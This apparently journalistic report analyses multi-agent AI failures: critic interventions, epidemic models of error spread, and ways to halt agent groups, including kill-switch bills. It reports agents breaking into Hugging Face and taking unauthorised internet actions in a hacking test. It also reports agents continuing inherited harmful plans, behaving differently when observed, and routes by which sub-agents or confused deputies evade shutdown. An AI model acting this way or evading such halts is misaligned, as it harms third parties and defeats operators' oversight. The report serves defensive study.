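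Replacing the reviewers with a language model removes the fatigue, but the model still needs testing. Given Han's results, the test should include cases with missing records, to check whether the model reports that it cannot tell.

### When acting on an accurate warning makes things worse

On 27 June OpenAI's responders had a correct alarm and did not act on it. Acting on a correct alarm can also do harm, as *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) found in a study of individual agents. The researchers trained a small language model, called a critic, to predict from an agent's steps so far whether the agent would fail its task. Given one run that would fail and one that would succeed, the critic rated the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time.

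When the critic estimated the chance of failure at above 60%, the system intervened, up to three times per task. It either undid the agent's latest action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning to reconsider. The experiments tested three models on questions that require several facts (HotPotQA), assistant tasks that involve the web and other tools, and simulated household chores.

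On the first two kinds of task, no form of intervention improved any model's average score. Qwen-3-8B answered 57% of the HotPotQA questions correctly without intervention and at most 54.7% with the critic. GLM-4.7 stayed at about 70% at best. MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64% to below 39% under every variant, and the share of questions it never answered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

The unanswered questions came from repeated interruptions. Asked which star of the series *Roseanne* appears in the film *Scream 2*, an agent running on Qwen-3-8B immediately had the right name, Laurie Metcalf. The critic intervened, the agent began a search, and the search triggered another intervention. The agent used up its steps without submitting an answer. Vasudev and colleagues traced all the harm on HotPotQA to questions like this one, which the agent would have answered correctly within its first two steps.

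Most of the damage seems to come from the interruption itself. In one comparison, Qwen-3-8B answered 51% of questions correctly when the critic interrupted it and 49% when it was interrupted equally often at random. Even a perfect critic would not have helped much. When the researchers counted only interventions on questions that the agent would otherwise have got wrong, the three models gained 4 to 8 percentage points. Letting an agent answer twice and always keeping the better answer would have gained 7 to 11 points, though that also assumes a perfect judge.

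### The condition for useful intervention

Suppose that a share *p* of runs would fail if left alone. Intervention rescues a share *r* of those and spoils a share *d* of the runs that would have succeeded. Out of *N* runs, it rescues *prN* and spoils (1 − *p*)*dN*. It therefore raises the number of successes only if

*pr* > (1 − *p*)*d*.

Solving for *p* gives *p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*), the failure rate above which intervention helps.

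On the household chores, Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time in a pilot with 50 tasks. Intervention rescued about 12% of the failures and spoiled about 56% of the successes. In every 100 tasks, it would therefore rescue about 10.7 of the 89 failures and spoil about 6.2 of the 11 successes, for a net gain of about 4.5 tasks. At these rates, intervention helps only when more than about 82% of tasks (0.56/0.68) would otherwise fail. In the full test, the best significant result was a gain of 2.8 percentage points.

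If only half the tasks would fail and the other two rates stayed the same, intervention would rescue 6 tasks in 100 and spoil 28. The critic could be just as accurate in both cases. Accuracy matters because it can lower *d*, but even if the critic never interrupts a good run, the gain is only *pr*, which is small when agents seldom recover.

The ratio of 7.3 spoiled tasks to one rescued that Vasudev and colleagues report for MiniMax-M2.1 is not safe to use in the formula, because it doesn't match their counts. Across HotPotQA and the assistant tasks combined, intervention spoiled 62 tasks and rescued 61. Dividing the share of successes spoiled (35%) by the share of failures rescued (12%) gives about 2.9 to 1. The reported ratio may describe HotPotQA alone, since a fall of 26 points with a 12% recovery rate would require about seven spoiled tasks for each one rescued. The collapse in MiniMax-M2.1's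 score is still well documented.

The researchers advise running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks with and without intervention before deploying it. They also advise against intervening in the first two steps of a task. But waiting does not always help. On the household chores, a rule that delayed intervention gave Qwen-3-8B no gain over leaving it alone, while the ordinary interventions improved its results. An operator also can't reuse the pilot's rates for a different model or kind of task, because the rates varied widely.

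For a group of agents, the rates would have to describe the outcome of the whole group. Pausing one agent may stall others that wait for its work or keep an error from reaching them, so a pilot would have to run the entire group with and without the pause.

The condition also treats a rescued run and a spoiled one as equally important, which is reasonable for quiz questions but not for a break-in. If a failure does damage *H* and spoiling a harmless run does damage *C*, intervention is worthwhile when *prH* > (1 − *p*)*dC*. Suppose only 1% of alarmed runs would end in serious harm, and a halt prevents half of that harm but ruins every harmless run it stops. Halting is still worthwhile if the harm is more than 198 times as bad as losing a run. An intrusion into another company could easily be that much worse than losing a hacking test that staff can repeat the following week. The same alarm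 might not justify halting agents that answer customers' questions, because a halt leaves people waiting and most errors are easy to correct.

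## When does an error spread through a group faster than it is corrected?

An operator does not need to halt a group that would soon drop an error by itself. Whether a group will do so depends on how readily its agents adopt a false claim from one another and how readily they abandon it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts an epidemic model to compare the two. In this model, an agent holds a claim if its output states the claim or depends on it, but not if it repeats the claim only to reject it.

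### A threshold for spread

The model gives each agent *i* a number *s*<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1, the probability that it holds the false claim in the current round. In the next round this probability becomes

(1 − *δ*)*s*<sub>i</sub> + (1 − *s*<sub>i</sub>)*f*<sub>i</sub>.

The first part covers an agent that already held the claim and kept it. The rate *δ* (delta) is the chance that an agent drops the claim in one round, whether it forgets the claim, corrects itself or checks an outside source. The second part covers an agent that did not hold the claim and picks it up. The chance that at least one of the agents it reads passes the claim on is *f*<sub>i</sub>. Each of those agents that holds the claim passes it on with probability *β* (beta), independently of the others. If *β* is 0.2 and an agent reads three others that all hold the claim, the chance that none of them passes it on is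 0.8³, or about 0.51, so *f*<sub>i</sub> is about 0.49.

Early on, when few agents hold the claim, growth also depends on who reads whom. A table *A* has a 1 wherever one agent reads another's output and a 0 everywhere else. Its largest eigenvalue, *ρ*(*A*), works as an effective number of contacts per agent. In each early round, the claim's presence in the group is multiplied by roughly

1 − *δ* + *βρ*(*A*).

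This factor is greater than 1, and the error grows, when *βρ*(*A*) > *δ*.

If four agents with *β* = 0.2 and *δ* = 0.4 each read the other three, *ρ*(*A*) is 3. Then *βρ*(*A*) is 0.6, which exceeds *δ*, and the growth factor is 1.2, so a rare error doubles in about four rounds.

If the same agents form a line and each reads only its immediate neighbours, the two at the ends have one contact each, the two in the middle have two, and *ρ*(*A*) is about 1.62. We can check this by giving the end agents a weight of 1 and the middle agents a weight of 1.62, then replacing each weight with the sum of its neighbours' weights. The new weights are 1.62 and 2.62, so each has grown by a factor of 1.62. In the line, *βρ*(*A*) is about 0.32, which is below 0.4, and the growth factor is 0.92. The error therefore halves in about nine rounds and dies out.

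An error above the threshold can level off before it takes over the whole group. In the fully connected example, the full equation gives a level at which each agent holds the claim about 29% of the time. If *δ* were 0.02 instead of 0.4, the level would be about 96%.

### What happened in six agent frameworks

Xie and colleagues tested six widely used frameworks for building groups of agents. LangChain and MetaGPT arrange agents in a one-way chain. LangGraph and CrewAI arrange them in a star, where a coordinator exchanges messages with several workers. In AutoGen and CAMEL, all agents read one shared conversation. When the researchers gave one agent an outdated notice about a data source, every agent came to rely on it in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89.2% did in LangChain. Agents assigned to review the work did not reliably stop the error.

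The results for the two chains do not fit the threshold. In a one-way chain, a claim never returns to an agent it has left, so *ρ*(*A*) is 0 and the formula predicts no growth. But the formula describes how an error compounds over many rounds, and an error can contaminate a whole chain of four agents in only three handoffs. At *β* = 0.92, the rate the researchers estimated for a chain in a separate test, the claim would reach the fourth agent about 78% of the time. Xie and colleagues describe their criterion as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

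In a star network, an error spreads much further when it starts with the coordinator. An error planted there reached every agent in both CrewAI and LangGraph. When the error started with a worker, average infection was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph, because the other workers could receive it only if the coordinator adopted it first.

Two groups whose agents are connected in the same way can still spread errors differently. In another test, which used disguised false claims, the error reached the final product in at least 98% of runs on LangGraph but in 32% to 52% on CrewAI. Differences in how the frameworks route and combine messages, which the table of connections leaves out, may explain the gap.

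### How readily agents drop an error

The drop rate of 0.4 in the worked example is much higher than any that Xie and colleagues measured. They first estimated the rates with a random codeword that five agents could pass on for five rounds. The best estimates of *δ* were between 0 and 0.025, though agents have little reason to reject a meaningless codeword. With false claims in real tasks, the estimates were still no higher than 0.10. If *δ* is 0.10, even the two-way line amplifies any error with *β* above about 0.06. The lowest *β* they found without a protective layer was 0.22, so rearranging the agents would not have been enough to prevent amplification.

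*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports much more correction. The researchers ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own. The researchers split the answers into single claims and matched each with its closest counterpart in the next answer. Across all handoffs, agents corrected 35.2% of the tracked claims, weakened 19.4%, left 21.3% as unsupported as before and made 7.3% worse. Most of the rest disappeared from the next answer, and 3.8% were true claims that the next agent wrongly changed or removed.

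In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 in the first answer to 0.272 in the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the agents lost some true material along with the errors.

The first score may have fallen as much because of the choice of models as because of correction. The third agents' average is identical to LLaMA-3-70B's, and the first agents' average matches GPT-5.3's, so each model appears to have kept the same place in these runs, with the one that hallucinated least always last. When the researchers changed the order, GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338 in last place, compared with about 0.418 in first place. Earlier answers seem to help a later agent, but by less than the headline result suggests.

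Agents probably correct more errors when they have independent knowledge of the subject. A model can reject a false statement about photosynthesis because its training covered the topic, but it has no independent knowledge to check an outdated notice about a project's data source against. Jamshidi and colleagues also planned to plant errors, which would have tested this, but their paper reports no results for that part.

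*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compares groups of agents with the people in Music Lab, an experiment in which listeners chose songs after seeing what others had chosen. In the second half of the experiment, songs' popularity among people moved closer to the songs' intrinsic appeal. Among agents under strong social influence, the gap between popularity and appeal barely changed on average. Groups corrected themselves only when the songs' appeal was strong relative to social influence. The agents might still have corrected themselves over a longer run.

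### Why late corrections work less well

Suppose a planning agent names the wrong data source. If someone notices immediately, they have to change only one line. A few steps later, three other agents have based the design, the code and the tests on that source. The correction now contradicts several documents that agree with one another, so an agent that weighs it against its context finds more support for the error.

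Xie and colleagues call this resistance consensus inertia. In their experiment, a correction at step 2 came after an average of 1.0 contaminated rounds, one at step 4 after 2.9 and one at step 6 after 3.9. These averages measure how much faulty work had accumulated, which will nearly always be more when the correction comes later, and not how often each correction succeeded.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that after agents had agreed too early, they later ignored a correction in 16.5% of cases, 1.62 times the rate expected if the two errors were unrelated. But premature agreement was also more common than expected after an ignored correction. Some groups may handle evidence badly throughout, in which case early agreement only partly explains the ignored corrections.

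The timing of checks also matters. In *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, Mishra (2026) studied agents that retrieve documents and reason about them in stages. Checking every stage reduced the spread of errors by 82.1%, while checking only the final output reduced it by 18.5%. A false premise is hard to see at the end because each later step may follow correctly from it. Checking more often, as well as earlier, may explain part of the advantage. Mishra tested only this type of system.

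### Detecting an error without blocking it

Xie and colleagues built a protective layer that intercepts messages between agents and splits them into individual claims. The layer compares each claim with a record of confirmed claims. It lets through claims that follow from the record and returns contradictory ones to the sender with the conflicting evidence. It treats all other claims as uncertain. The fast setting forwards these labeled as unverified. The balanced setting checks those from influential agents, such as coordinators, against outside evidence, and the strict setting checks them all.

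The researchers compared the layer with three other defences on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, using plain and disguised false claims. The table gives token counts as a rough measure of cost.

| Defence | Final product free of the error | Error-free and usable | Tokens per usable run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Claim-tracking layer, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
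| Claim-tracking layer, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Claim-tracking layer, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| Guardrail that replaces whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Guard on the order in which agents act | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

The last two defences often kept the error out of the final product, but they also stopped most groups from producing anything usable. The claim-tracking layer avoided that problem, but in some cases it performed worse than its averages. On LangGraph, its fast setting kept only 58% of runs clean against one type of disguised claim. The layer also checked claims against a knowledge base built by the researchers, and an office may have no such reference for facts about its own projects.

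Detection alone achieved almost nothing. When Xie and colleagues kept the detector running but removed the layer's ability to block and return messages, only 3.1% of runs stayed clean, compared with 2.2% without any protection, and the system used nearly five times as many tokens as it did without protection. They removed blocking and returning together, so the result does not show which of the two does more. They call returning a message a rollback, although it does not restore a checkpoint.

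Even with the layer on, the groups remained above the threshold. In AutoGen, the strict setting reduced the estimated *β* from 0.26 to 0.05 and the final share of agents holding the claim from 76% to 8%. But the estimated *δ* in the protected runs was 0, so the model still predicts growth, at about 15% per round instead of 68%. The layer kept the error from spreading widely during these runs, but the error might do so in a much longer run.

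Blocking also removes correct information when the detector is wrong. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) measured how accuracy changes when an agent no longer receives an earlier agent's message. On BIRD, a set of database questions, removing wrong messages raised accuracy by 10.9 percentage points. Across the benchmarks, removing correct messages lowered it by 20.7 to 25.4 points. Blocking therefore raises accuracy on BIRD only if more than about 66% of the messages the detector flags are wrong. On another benchmark, where removing wrong messages raised accuracy by only 1.7 points, the threshold is about 94%.

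Another option is to leave the message in place and add a correction. In the same study, the correction worked best when it gave the error's exact location. A general warning helped less, and a warning that pointed to the wrong place did not help.

### From one unsafe agent to the next

Agents can pass on harmful plans as well as false statements. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into a first unsafe act, its adoption by other agents, and recovery. A first unsafe act becomes likely in a large group even if each agent rarely acts unsafely. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe act in 10,000 independent decisions is about 63%.

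How far a faulty plan spreads depends on how many other agents receive it before the first agent is stopped, and on the probability that each adopts it. Multiplying the two gives the reproduction number, the average number of agents that one affected agent affects directly. If each affected agent hands its work to two others, and each of those adopts the plan with probability 0.4, the reproduction number is 0.8 and the chain reaches an average of five agents, including the first, before it ends. With an adoption probability of 0.55, the reproduction number is 1.1, and the chain may keep growing in a large population.

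Wu and colleagues measured whether an agent would continue unsafe work that another had begun. They wrote 20 scenarios involving tasks such as software releases, refunds and medical messages. In each, a modified Qwen model with weakened refusals began an unsafe run, which ended after the model had chosen a harmful action but before it carried it out. A new agent then received the record of this run as the preceding work, with the instruction "Continue". For comparison, they also gave the agent an ordinary task and an open request for the same harmful action. The table shows how often each model carried out the harmful action.

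| Model | Ordinary task | Open harmful request | Inherited unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The models were much more likely to finish harmful work than to start it on request, except for Qwen, which rarely refused to do either. A test that used only open requests would therefore have underestimated how easily they continue another agent's harmful plan. Each percentage comes from only 20 runs, and zero harmful runs out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, so the first column cannot show how rare unsafe acts are in ordinary work.

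Harmful actions became much less frequent when the researchers cut the inherited record short. DeepSeek then took none, and GLM-5.3 Flash took them in 5% to 20% of runs, depending on the cut. All six harmful GLM runs came from the 22 of 60 shortened records that still contained a complete tool call. A complete tool call may influence a model more than a long but unfinished plan, although the researchers did not vary the two independently.

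But a run can avoid harm without recovering from the error. Of DeepSeek's 60 runs with shortened records, 22 timed out, 38 ended unresolved and none completed the task safely. *When to Intervene?* (2026) counts an agent as recovered only if it resolves the error through its own later reasoning and actions. Wu and colleagues did not measure recovery in this sense, and they did not pass a plan through several agents in succession.

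One team tested whether supposedly separate agents could reach one another. In the default setup of a public tool for testing agents, two containers that were meant to be separate shared a network, and information passed between them. Switching off the receiving container's network blocked the transfer. The test involved no language model, so it showed that a path existed but not whether agents would find it. The team's other proposals, such as quarantining affected agents and training agents to resist inherited plans, remain untested.

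### Where the comparison with disease breaks down

As epidemic models predict, a few well-connected agents can spread an error far more than the rest. In the attack study *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), the three largest spreaders directly infected 19, 16 and 12 agents. This is a reason to concentrate protection on the agents that many others read. Xie and colleagues' balanced setting did this and kept almost as many runs clean as their strict setting, while using about half as many tokens.

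The comparison with disease is weaker for repeated exposure. In the equation, each contact is a separate chance of infection, but three agents may repeat a claim from the same source. An agent that notices this can count their reports as one piece of evidence, while an agent that takes their agreement as proof may be more easily persuaded by the third repetition than by the first. An agent that drops the claim doesn't gain lasting immunity either, because it still runs on the same model and can adopt the claim again the next time it reads it.

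The largest difference from the simple model of disease is that a message can outlast every agent that holds it. In *From Spark to Fire*, a claim spreads only from agents that still hold it, so it disappears once they have all dropped it. But an agent can pick up a claim from a file much later. *Mind Viruses* (2026) includes the log of an agent that had copied a rule from another agent into its own standing instructions. The agent began a new session already following the rule and soon urged a third agent to copy it. Some diseases also survive outside their hosts, as cholera does in water, but the simple model leaves this out.

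Ordinary memory management doesn't reliably remove such content. *Zombie Agents* (2026) found that planted instructions could survive when a system shortened or summarised an agent's memory. Blocking one route may also leave harmful content another way to spread. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers disabled the agents' dedicated memory, and some agents passed harmful goals on through shared files instead.

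A shared file can sustain an error that would otherwise die out. Suppose we add to the model a file that each agent reads every round, with a 10% chance of adopting the false claim from it. If *δ* = 0.4 and the agents never pass the claim to one another, the share holding it settles at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20%, where as many agents adopt the claim as drop it each round. The share would be higher in the two-way line, where agents also pass it on. Correcting every agent at once would bring the share to zero for only one round, whereas deleting the file would let the error die out.

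## Who can stop a group of agents, and how is it done?

When an error keeps spreading, an operator can either tell the agents to stop or take away their means of acting. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* explains that an agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. The model might not follow an instruction to stop, much as the agents in AI Village kept searching despite people's corrections. But if the harness blocks an action, the agent can't take it, however the model responds.

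### What each kind of halt leaves running

| Measure | What it stops | What may continue | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | Actions that need those logins or keys | The agent itself, its messages, and access under other logins | Every agent that shares the login loses access |
| Isolate some agents | Traffic between them and everything else | Work inside the isolated group, and requests already sent | Other agents wait for their results |
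| Pause a workflow | New steps in that workflow | Other workflows and outside services | Delay, and agents that resume with the same error |
| Pass a shutdown order down | The supervising agent and every sub-agent the order reaches | Sub-agents it does not reach, and queued tasks | Half-finished work |
| Limit each agent's life | Agents that outlast the limit | Everything until the limit expires | Long but legitimate tasks end early |
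| Cap numbers and spending | Growth beyond the cap | Harmful activity below the cap | Slower service when demand is high |
| Stop the model | The next step of every agent that runs on it | Ordinary software, and agents on other models | Everyone who uses the model loses it |

Revoking credentials works only if some system checks them before each action. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000, notices during the negotiations that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. Reid and colleagues recommend a fresh check at every privileged action and say that a change of permissions must interrupt agents mid-task.

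An agent that has lost its credentials can also ask another agent to act for it. If the second agent has access and assumes the request is authorised, it carries out the action. This is called the confused deputy problem. Language models are prone to it because developers generally don't train them to question whether an instruction is authorised.

An operator also cannot revoke somebody else's login. On 11 July, OpenAI could have cancelled its own agents' accounts, but only Hugging Face could cancel the Hugging Face logins that the agents were using.

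Stopping a few agents while the rest keep running is easier if each has its own identity. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises firms to list all their agents, divide them into small groups and give each workload an identity whose access they can revoke separately.

Operators can combine these measures, as the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did in July 2026. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, describes a hacking test in which the institute deliberately gave agents internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet. After noticing unusual data transfers on 28 July, the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. It found no resulting harm, though one agent had tried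 to get malicious code into a public software project and failed only because a human maintainer rejected it.

Time limits and caps are weaker, but they work even when nobody has noticed a problem. Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends credentials that expire, so that agents don't run "in perpetuity". If every agent can run for only an hour, one that escapes control at a random moment has half an hour left on average. The limit achieves little if an agent can launch a successor with a full hour, so a successor should get only the time its parent had left.

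Caps on the number of agents and their request rates limit the damage a group can do. If a platform allows 20 agents at once and 30 requests a minute from each, the group can send at most 600 requests a minute. An operator who takes ten minutes to respond may still have to deal with 6,000 requests.

### The sub-agent that outlives its supervisor

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task among other agents, often sub-agents that it launches itself. Each sub-agent runs as a separate process with its own instructions, so terminating the orchestrator does not stop it. The sub-agent continues to plan and act until it has finished its part, and then has no supervisor to report to. An operator who was watching the group through the orchestrator can no longer see the sub-agent. Reid and colleagues call such a sub-agent orphaned.

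One way to stop a group of agents is recursive shutdown. An orchestrator that receives a shutdown order passes it to its sub-agents, which pass it to any agents they have launched. This fails if the orchestrator has crashed or an operator has killed its process, because it can no longer pass the order on. The platform that runs the agents should therefore keep its own list of them so that it can stop each one directly.

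An operator can also make stopping the default. Suppose each sub-agent's credentials expire after five minutes, and the platform renews them only while the supervisor is running. A sub-agent whose supervisor has stopped then loses access within five minutes, even if no stop order reaches it. But a short fault in the renewal system also halts healthy agents.

### One halt order, step by step

Suppose an online retailer's orchestrator has four sub-agents that issue refunds. Each takes one refund a minute from a queue and submits it to an outside payment company, which sends the money at 10:30. At 10:00 a manager discovers that the agents have been using an old price list, so all the refunds are too high. Twelve are already with the payment company and another 60 are in the queue.

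If the manager terminates only the orchestrator, the four sub-agents keep running and empty the queue by 10:15, and the payment company then has 72 wrong refunds to pay.

Suppose the manager instead starts by revoking the key the agents use to submit refunds, and the key stops working two minutes later, at 10:02. By then the sub-agents have submitted eight more refunds, so the payment company has 20 and 52 remain in the queue. The sub-agents are still running, and one of them might ask the retailer's bookkeeping agent, which has its own key, to submit the rest.

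Next the manager freezes the queue, because it is ordinary software that keeps giving tasks to any agent that requests one and may launch new agents when tasks pile up. Without the freeze, the 52 refunds would go out as soon as somebody restored the key.

The manager then sends the shutdown command to the orchestrator, which passes it to the four sub-agents. One of them had launched a helper to look up old orders, and that helper is missing from the manager's list. The platform's list includes it, so the platform can stop it directly.

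None of this affects the 20 refunds at the payment company, because a halt inside the retailer does not bind that company. The manager has until 10:30 to ask the company to cancel them, which will work only if it accepts such requests. After 10:30, the retailer can only try to get the money back.

Finally, the manager has to confirm that everything has stopped. The payment company's records show whether any request arrived after 10:02. They are better evidence than a message from the orchestrator that all work has ended, since the orchestrator may have no record of the helper.

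Revoking the key first stopped the harm from growing while the manager dealt with the slower steps. But in a system that controls machinery, cutting access first could leave a valve open or a vehicle moving, so the operator would have to bring the equipment to a safe state before revoking access.

### How to test that a whole team has stopped

Homeland Security Newswire proposes that organisations test this in advance with a stand-down drill. The organisation tells its agents to stand down, then checks that they have stopped acting and can no longer access any system. It has to run the drill while the agents are working as a team, because a test of the orchestrator alone would pass in the retailer's system and miss the helper. The article recommends that an organisation give agents no access to its systems until it is sure they will stop, especially in national security and critical infrastructure.

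Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical failure that such a drill should reveal. An operator of a military logistics system suspends its authority to redirect shipments. The main screen acknowledges the order, but a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service until it is too late to cancel them safely. To catch it, testers have to withdraw permission halfway through a task and then check records that the agents cannot alter, kept by the systems that grant permissions and carry out actions.

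Testers also have to measure how long the whole deployment takes to reach a safe state after permission is withdrawn. An average can be misleading. If nine processes stop within five seconds and the tenth takes ten minutes, the average is about a minute, but the tenth may do all the damage. Eurasia Review recommends that testers report the workload and conditions behind each result, and that an organisation reassess the system whenever it changes the model or adds a tool, permission or form of delegation.

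In the refund system, a drill could use dummy payments and start when the queue is full. It would show whether the freeze works and whether the platform's list is complete, but it would show how quickly the real payment company cancels requests only if that company took part.

A drill is less informative if the halt relies on agents' cooperation, because an agent may comply in a test but not in ordinary use. To look for such differences, Reid and colleagues suggest changing only whether an agent is told that it is being evaluated, that it is in real use or that nobody is monitoring it, and comparing its behaviour. The main concern with a halt that removes access is that agents might interfere with the mechanism itself. OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a package store in June, so a halt that depended on that store would have been unsafe.

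### Who has the authority to halt

An organisation that runs every agent can stop all of them, but it still has to decide who gives the order. Reid and colleagues recommend that reviewers be able to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke access to tools or switch to manual work. Without these powers, reviewers can approve actions but cannot meaningfully intervene. Whoever gives the order also needs direct access to the controls and, as Eurasia Review adds, a recovery procedure they have rehearsed.

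The decision is harder when a company buys its agents from a supplier. IT Brew asks whether the supplier or the customer's head of IT should shut them down. The customer can halt its own agents but not the model they run on. The supplier can stop the model, but that may also halt other customers' agents. Their contract should therefore specify which of them acts and when.

When several organisations share an environment, each can halt only its own agents. Reid and colleagues suggest a waiting period before transactions between organisations become final, so that either side can step in. They also suggest circuit breakers, rules that halt activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. The shared platform could first slow the agents down and then, if the quantity kept rising, pause the whole environment. Reid and colleagues advise keeping the exact thresholds secret so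 that agents don't learn to stay just below them.

Partners have to agree on such powers before anything goes wrong, because during a failure each may believe its own agents are behaving correctly, and a halt that protects one partner can cost another money. A partner may also not know there is a problem, so Reid and colleagues want participants to commit to reporting incidents to one another.

Nobody can halt a whole group of agents on the open internet. Jason Rebholz, co-founder of the security company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal off switch would be like trying to "shut down the internet globally". He advises organisations to control their own agents and keep outside agents from abusing their systems, as Hugging Face did when it locked out OpenAI's agents.

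An organisation can still reduce how much it might have to stop. One of the two designs that Reid and colleagues describe for open environments limits an agent to narrow goals and a small set of tools. This makes the agent less useful, but it can do less harm before someone stops it.

Companies that run models or rent out computers can each halt the agents that depend on them. In a group like AI Village, whose agents ran on models from three companies, stopping one company's model would leave the agents that use other models working. If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with a copy can keep running it after the developer shuts down its own service.

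### What the law requires

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would let the federal government order a shutdown. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before its term ended in early January.

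The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. Companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend individual accounts and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the secretary of homeland security would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or moving services that depend on it to a backup.

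The secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident had occurred. Covered incidents include sabotage of a lawful shutdown order, concealment from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this definition could cover a group of agents that takes up a harmless side project, but any order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

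The company would carry out the order itself, and officials would get no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check its compliance. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

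It is unclear whether the bill would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal test. Most of them also ran on an unreleased model, and Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that companies offer to others. But the bill could be read more broadly. It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were outside that environment. It also defines a covered system only by its development cost, and the requirement to offer a system to others is part of the definition of a covered company. OpenAI might therefore qualify because of the models it sells, and then have duties for its other models too.

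Another American proposal, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development, even before an incident, if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members announced in September, would ask a federal standards agency for guidelines on tracking agents and verifying who built them. These could help operators keep the complete list of agents that a halt requires. IT Brew also mentions a Senate bill, announced in September, that proposes an "emergency button" for shutting down AI systems.

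Three US agencies published voluntary practices on 16 October, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The agencies define a "control incident" as a significant action that a highly capable agent takes without instruction from its operator or an attacker, and that breaches limits on its task or on human oversight. The practices are mainly for training and evaluation, where the Kill Switch Act may not apply.

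The UK government rejected a kill switch that Lord Clement-Jones had proposed as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, the government argued that Britain cannot simply turn AI off, and that blocking models at home would not stop people elsewhere from building or misusing them.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to assess and reduce risks, protect the model and its infrastructure against attack, and report serious incidents promptly. TechRadar notes that Article 55 does not mention a shutdown button. Article 14 does, but it covers high-risk uses of AI, where a person overseeing the system should be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

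### Would a power to order shutdowns help?

In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, and that the government needs clear authority and a process to shut down systems that could do catastrophic harm. He adds that advanced models are already breaking into other companies' systems without authorisation.

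OpenAI's conduct partly supports his argument, since its staff received a correct alarm on 27 June and let the run continue. But an emergency order would probably have come too late, because nobody connected the attack on Hugging Face with OpenAI's agents until 20 July, a week after it had ended. The duty to maintain a shutdown capability might have helped more. OpenAI took until 29 July to stop every version of the model, partly because it had missed one when counting them.

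Critics doubt that the government could use such a power well. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that officials would very probably be unable to use the bill immediately against an intrusion. He considers misuse more likely. He also expects companies to do only what the rules require, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety" where they might otherwise have competed to be safer. That risk depends on what the rules measure, because a company would find it harder to fake a successful drill in front of an inspector than to certify on paper that it has a shutdown capability.

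The article in TechRadar, by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, makes a more practical objection. A large organisation may use thousands of models, agents and outside services that depend on one another, so shutting them all down because of one agent could do more damage than the agent. The article proposes that organisations instead map what each agent can reach, so that they can revoke its access to one database and leave everything else running.

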